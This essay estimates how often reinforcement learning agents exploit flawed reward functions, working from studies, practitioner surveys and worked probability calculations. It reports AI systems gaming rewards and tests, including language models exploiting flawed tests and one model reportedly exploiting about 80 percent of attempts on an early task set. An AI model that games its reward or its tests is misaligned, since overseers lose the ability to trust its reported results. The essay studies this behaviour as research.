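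Even when exploits are rare per task, a large share of models can exploit at least one task. If a model exploits 0.6 percent of tasks, as DeepSeek-V3 did, the chance of at least one exploit in 100 similar tasks is about 45 percent (1 − 0.994¹⁰⁰). With enough tasks, nearly every model would count as one that exploits its tests.

A finished model also gets no reward during a test. It may take a shortcut because shortcuts led to reward in training or because it misunderstood the instructions, and the exploit rate counts both cases. Its developers have usually looked for such behaviour and tried to train it away before release. A rate measured on released models therefore misses some exploits that occurred during development, as an audit of published reward functions does.

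### The counts side by side

The table gives the main figure from each study, with those least affected by deliberate selection first.

| Study | What they counted | How they chose the cases | Fraction exploited | How they detected it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toromanoff and colleagues | Atari games, mostly one run each | all 61 available games | 5 of 61, or 6 with Bowling | noticed while studying the agents |
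| Bellemare and colleagues | Atari games | 60 games | 8 of 60 | researchers' rough classification |
| Mania and colleagues | runs, 100 for each of 6 robots | standard walking tasks | odd gaits seen but not counted | watching the robots |
| Ibarz and colleagues | Atari games with a frozen reward model | 6 standard games and 3 that are hard to explore | 3 of 9 | game score fell while the learned reward rose |
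| Shihab and colleagues | episodes during training | 15 environments, 3 built to elicit hacking | no usable rate | experts for 14%, software for the rest |
| Pan and colleagues | reward functions | faulty on purpose | 5 of 9 | true reward fell as agents became more capable |
| Karwowski and colleagues | combinations of problem and proxy | random proxies | 19.3% of 30,400 | calculated from the true reward |
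| Thaman | tasks attempted by finished models | every task offers a shortcut | 0% to 13.9%, depending on the model | rules applied to logs, with a check by hand |
| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues | attempts by finished models | 8 settings built to be gameable | 32% to 170% higher after reinforcement learning | a separate rule for each setting |
| EleutherAI | problems attempted after training on exploits | every problem has a flawed test | under 5% (Qwen), about 25% (GPT-OSS) | flawed tests compared with secure ones |
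| METR, as reported by Rogero | attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 | an early version of one task set | about 80% | METR's review of the attempts |

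## What can be inferred about the runs that trained as intended?

Nobody has followed a set of ordinary projects from the first draft of the reward to the last run and recorded how each run ended. Most studies that count cases use either tasks with a known flaw or games with a built-in score. Any estimate of how many runs trained as intended therefore has to combine surveys, audits and rules of thumb, with assumptions where data are missing.

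### From "ever met it" to a rate per project

Morovati and colleagues asked 65 practitioners whether they had ever faced challenges with reward, and 86 percent said yes. To convert this into a rate per project, suppose every project has the same probability p of running into the problem, whatever happened in the others. Someone who has done n projects then has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ of never having met it. If E is the share of people who have met it, (1 − p)ⁿ equals 1 − E, and solving for p gives

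p = 1 − (1 − E)^(1/n)

The survey did not ask respondents how many projects they had done. Since 46 percent had more than three years' experience and 14 percent had less than one, the number must vary a lot. The table gives the result for three values of n, along with the lowest and highest possible rates if projects are not all alike.

| Projects per person | Rate from the formula | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
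| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 33% | 17% | 86% |
| 10 | 18% | 9% | 86% |
| 20 | 9% | 4% | 86% |

The last two columns need no formula. A yes means that a person had at least one affected project. If everyone had ten projects, the 86 percent who answered yes could have had anywhere from one affected project each, which is 8.6 percent of all projects, to ten each, which is 86 percent.

The formula's answer is too low when some people have trouble more often than others. Suppose 14 people in 100 never write a reward function and never have trouble with one, while the other 86 have trouble in half of their projects. After ten projects, nearly all of the 86 will have met the problem, so E is 86 percent and the formula gives 18 percent, but the true rate is 43 percent. The answer is also too low when people have done different numbers of projects and the formula uses the average.

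Differences between one person's projects have the opposite effect. If everyone does nine projects with ready-made rewards and no trouble, and one with an 86 percent chance of trouble, the formula still gives 18 percent, but the true rate is 8.6 percent. Both kinds of difference surely exist, and the survey doesn't show which matters more. (The sample is also small. The true E could plausibly be anywhere from 76 to 92 percent, which for ten projects gives between 13 and 23 percent.)

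The formula's rates are probably all too high for exploited reward bugs, because the 86 percent covers every kind of difficulty with rewards, including not knowing how to program one. If half of those who said yes had seen an agent exploit its reward, E would be 43 percent and the rate for ten projects would be about 5.5 percent, less than a third of the original figure.

As a check, we can use the other survey, in which Booth and colleagues asked 24 designers only about their latest reward function, so no conversion is needed. Seven of them (29 percent) had removed a loophole. If that rate held for every project, 82 percent of designers would have met a loophole after five projects and 97 percent after ten. At least 13 of the 24 (54 percent) had changed their reward for some reason. At that rate, 79 percent of designers would have had trouble with rewards after two projects and 90 percent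 after three.

So the two surveys agree only if the typical respondent in the larger one had written two or three reward functions, or if the 24 designers had unusually hard tasks. The first explanation seems more likely, since many people contribute to reinforcement learning projects without writing a reward function. In that case, n should count only the projects for which a person wrote the reward function, and the rows for 10 and 20 projects apply to few people.

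### A reward function from first draft to publication

A flawed reward function appears on a curated list only if an agent exploits it, someone notices, and someone reports it. There is some evidence about each step, but it rarely covers ordinary projects.

| Question | Best evidence | What nobody has counted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the draft faulty? | 16 of 30 functions for a small test task (Booth and colleagues); 7 of 9 published driving functions (Knox and colleagues) | first drafts in real projects |
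| Does an agent exploit the fault? | 5 of 9 deliberate faults (Pan and colleagues); 19.3% of cases with random faults (Karwowski and colleagues) | faults that designers made by accident |
| Does anyone notice? | 18 of 24 designers had watched the trained agent (Booth and colleagues) | exploits that everyone missed |
| Does the designer fix it? | 7 of 24 had removed a loophole (Booth and colleagues) | loopholes that designers saw and left in |
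| Does anyone report it? | 32 anecdotes chosen from 90 submissions (Lehman and colleagues) | exploits that nobody submitted |

The two figures for faulty functions come from late in the process, after designers had already discarded some drafts. Systems in which an AI model writes the reward functions could supply the missing data, because they can log every draft. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares such systems, describes one round in which a model wrote eight reward functions for a robot that had to press a button. After equal training, the best function produced a robot that succeeded 89 percent of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded. A low success rate could mean that a draft had a reward bug or that it was merely hard to learn from, so someone would still have to look at the failures.

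Watching the agent doesn't always help. For the same study, two of the researchers watched videos of trained robots and rated whether they had completed their task. The ratings agreed well with the benchmark's own scores on a set of tabletop tasks (a correlation of 0.78), but less well on tasks where a robot assists a patient (0.36) and on tasks for humanoid robots (0.26). Viewers can't see in a video how much force a robot applies. One high-scoring robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch at one point pressed on the arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

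A policy can also score well while behaving in an obviously odd way. Of 67 trained humanoid policies, nine earned more than 75 percent of the benchmark's reward and would have counted as successes by score alone, but the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers also programmed two silly behaviours by hand, hopping while facing backwards and rocking in place, and these earned about as much, so a quirk of training can't be the only explanation. This doesn't quite establish a reward bug, because a natural walk might earn as much or more, in which case the reward simply doesn't account for style.

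Knox and colleagues add that some loopholes limit an agent's performance without dominating it, and that these are harder to find by observation. For example, a car that hugs the middle of the track still completes the lap.

Researchers who notice an exploit don't always improve the reward function. Irpan describes a 2017 project at Salesforce in which researchers trained a model to summarise text, using an automatic score called ROUGE as the reward. The model got the highest ROUGE score of any they tried, but its summaries included fragments such as "In. . . And.", so they chose a different model. In a tally of final systems, this project would count as a success with no exploit.

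Most missing cases are probably missing because nobody reported them. Knox and colleagues wrote to eight driving teams and learned from them how they had tuned their rewards. Lehman and colleagues suggest that surprising results stay out of papers because they often don't answer the question the experiment was for, and because surprise is subjective and so fits badly into scientific prose.

A rough calculation suggests that Krakovna's list is far from complete. The list had just over 70 examples according to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), and many of those came from published papers or from evolutionary algorithms. Morovati and colleagues found 7,244 GitHub repositories, created between 2010 and January 2023, that mention deep reinforcement learning in their descriptions. If one in ten involved writing a new reward function, and 29 percent of those ran into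 a loophole, there would be about 210 loopholes. If half involved a new reward function, there would be about 1,050. The repositories include copies of one another, and the 29 percent comes from only 24 people, but it is hard to choose plausible numbers that would change the conclusion.

### Four kinds of missing run

Curated lists leave out runs that succeeded as intended, runs that failed for ordinary reasons, exploits that designers fixed without reporting them, and exploits that nobody noticed. The table below follows 1,000 hypothetical first-draft reward functions, each used to train one agent. It assumes that half of the drafts are faulty and that 30 percent of all runs learn nothing useful. Among the agents that learn from a faulty reward, 40 percent are assumed to exploit it and the rest to behave as intended. Designers are assumed to notice 80 percent of the exploits and report 5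 percent of those they notice. The first three assumptions roughly follow the evidence, but the last two are guesses.

| Outcome | Runs | Effect of leaving these runs out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success as intended | 560 | makes exploits look more common |
| Ordinary failure | 300 | makes exploits look more common |
| Exploit fixed without comment | 106 | makes exploits look rarer |
| Exploit nobody saw | 28 | makes exploits look rarer |
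| Exploit reported | 6 | none, since these are on the list |

The true rate is 14 percent. Someone who sees only the six exploits on the list may conclude that agents usually exploit their rewards. Dividing those six by the 1,000 runs gives 0.6 percent, which is too low by a factor of more than 20. If designers reported 1 percent of the exploits they noticed instead of 5 percent, the list would have about one entry, even though the agents had behaved the same way.

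The unseen exploits cause a second error because they also get counted as successes. A researcher who counted successful runs by their scores would get 588 instead of 560.

Which runs matter also depends on the rate one wants to estimate. Successful runs don't affect the share of failed runs that are due to exploits, but a list that leaves out ordinary failures gives a misleading estimate of that share.

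### Two kinds of success

Some of the runs that trained as intended rewarded the intended goal directly. In a two-player game, an agent can get 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and Irpan calls such rewards "ungameable". Irpan also cites a system that designs neural networks and whose reward is each network's accuracy on held-out data, which is close to what its users care about. It needed about 12,800 trial networks to find an excellent design. AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that no expert expected, and Krakovna and colleagues call this surprise desirable because the task was correctly specified.

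An agent trained with a correct reward can still perform poorly. Irpan and colleagues trained an agent on a simple mathematical game against an opponent that played perfectly. The agent learned to play very well, but it played worse against weaker opponents, which it had never faced. The run had gone as intended, and the weakness came from training against a single opponent.

Other runs trained as intended only because someone had repaired the reward after earlier runs went wrong. The Lego-stacking arm and the Gran Turismo driver are examples, and the same is probably true of most agents whose designers wrote their own reward. Only four of the 24 designers surveyed by Booth and colleagues had seen no suboptimal behaviour in their latest project. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 36 percent.

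A million successful runs of a chess program would bring the overall rate of exploits close to zero but give a robot designer no useful information. A successful final run with a repaired reward function is more relevant, but it shows only that the repairs worked for that task, learning algorithm and length of training, while the first draft of the next robot's reward function will not have had such repairs.

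### A rough range for runs

For projects in which people write their own reward, one can put a wide range on the share of runs that went as intended. The share of exploited runs is

L × d × s

where L is the share of projects with a loophole, d is the share of such a project's runs that use a draft with the loophole, and s is the share of those runs in which the agent exploits it. Taking L as 29 percent, suppose first that a team spends one run in 20 on the bad draft and a third of agents find the loophole. Then about 0.5 percent of all runs are exploited. If half of the runs use the bad draft and every agent finds the loophole, the figure is about 15 percent. The 200-run example, at 6 percent, falls between these.

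Irpan collected rules of thumb that put the rate of ordinary failures between 30 percent, when everything is well tuned, and 50 percent, when the code is new. If these rates hold for the runs in which the reward was not exploited, about 43 to 70 percent of all runs went as intended.

This range is based on guesses, because no study of ordinary projects has measured d or s, and L misses loopholes that nobody noticed. Runs made while a team is still debugging its code would fail far more often. But to conclude that a loophole was exploited in most runs, one would have to assume that most projects have a loophole and that teams spend most of their runs on it without fixing it. The designers' answers don't support that.

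### "Nearly everyone has met it"

Several authors treat exploitation of the reward function as normal in reinforcement learning. Krakovna and colleagues write that "these behaviours are common", and Pan and colleagues call reward hacking "widely observed". In a passage quoted in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Amodei and co-authors reason that reward hacking may be a deep and general problem because it has turned up in so many domains.

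These statements rest largely on collected examples, which cannot show how often exploitation occurs, and some rely on others. For example, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite Krakovna and colleagues for the claim that exploitation is common. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds that most practical reward functions are hackable to some degree, but a reward function can be hackable without being exploited. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) gives a rate of 21.3 percent across 2,156 expert-labelled episodes, but these appear to be the episodes that Shihab and colleagues used, so the figure has the same problems as theirs.

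The finding that 29 percent of designers had removed a loophole from their latest reward function supports the same view better than the lists do. At that rate, anyone who writes reward functions professionally should expect to find a loophole within a few projects, even without counting the exploits that designers miss, and it is reasonable to call that "routine".

The argument fails because most practitioners can encounter an exploit even if very few runs contain one. Suppose one run in 500 is exploited, independently of the others, and a practitioner does 1,000 runs over several years. The chance of encountering at least one exploit is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 percent, which happens to be the share of practitioners who reported trouble with rewards. The survey result is therefore compatible with exploits in only 0.2 percent of runs. Real exploits cluster in bad drafts of reward functions,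 so the rate per run could be higher and still produce the same 86 percent, but we can't tell from the survey how much higher.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* also objects that most clear examples come from toy environments like the boat race. This limits what the examples show about systems in use, but it matters less for claims about research, where most people were training agents in toy environments anyway.

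Another reply is that exploits are frequent but don't matter much, because developers fix them. In a discussion of *the era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment* on the forum LessWrong, one participant expects "the usual agent debugging loop" to keep working on newer systems. Another agrees that companies will soon fix the known cases, since they have an incentive to, but thinks the real question is whether developers can keep building more capable systems without solving the general problem. Neither disputes how often exploits occur. If the debugging loop works, it also explains how final runs can succeed even though exploits are frequent in early ones.

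### "Most runs fail for duller reasons"

Irpan put the opposite view most clearly, calling reward hacking the exception. Irpan also wrote that researchers run into negative results most often, but that positive ones are easier to write up. The reproducibility studies support this, and so do the rough ranges above, in which ordinary failures are 2 to 100 times as common as exploits. Many flawed rewards also do little harm, such as the tests that EleutherAI's models were so slow to exploit.

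This version of the argument is convincing for runs. A researcher in 2018 who found an agent behaving badly and knew nothing else about it should have guessed that the cause was a poor local optimum, a bug in the code or an unlucky seed.

It is less convincing as evidence that the rewards were sound. An agent that learns nothing can't exploit anything, so a failed run provides almost no information about the reward function. Suppose a reward is faulty and every agent that learns exploits it. If half of the runs fail for ordinary reasons, the other 50 percent exploit the reward. If better algorithms cut the ordinary failures to 10 percent, 90 percent exploit it, although the reward hasn't changed. The fair comparison is with the runs that reached a high score. In the example of 1,000 drafts, exploits make up 14 percent of all runs but 20 percent of those in which the agent learned something.

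In a related reply, Krakovna and colleagues argue that even when a task is only slightly misspecified, a very good algorithm might find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm would miss it and stay closer to what the designer wanted. If so, a low rate of exploits with weak agents would not predict the rate with strong ones. Pan and colleagues found this pattern with some of the faulty rewards they tested.

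Krakovna and colleagues also point out that an exploit does not matter to someone who only wants to know whether an algorithm can maximise a given reward. For that purpose, it is even a good sign. The impression that runs mostly failed for more ordinary reasons therefore partly reflects what researchers were testing.

Irpan still thought designers should be wary, and the same essay recommends imagining reinforcement learning as a demon that deliberately misinterprets the reward and looks for the laziest local optimum. Irpan admits this is a bit ridiculous but found it a productive way to think.
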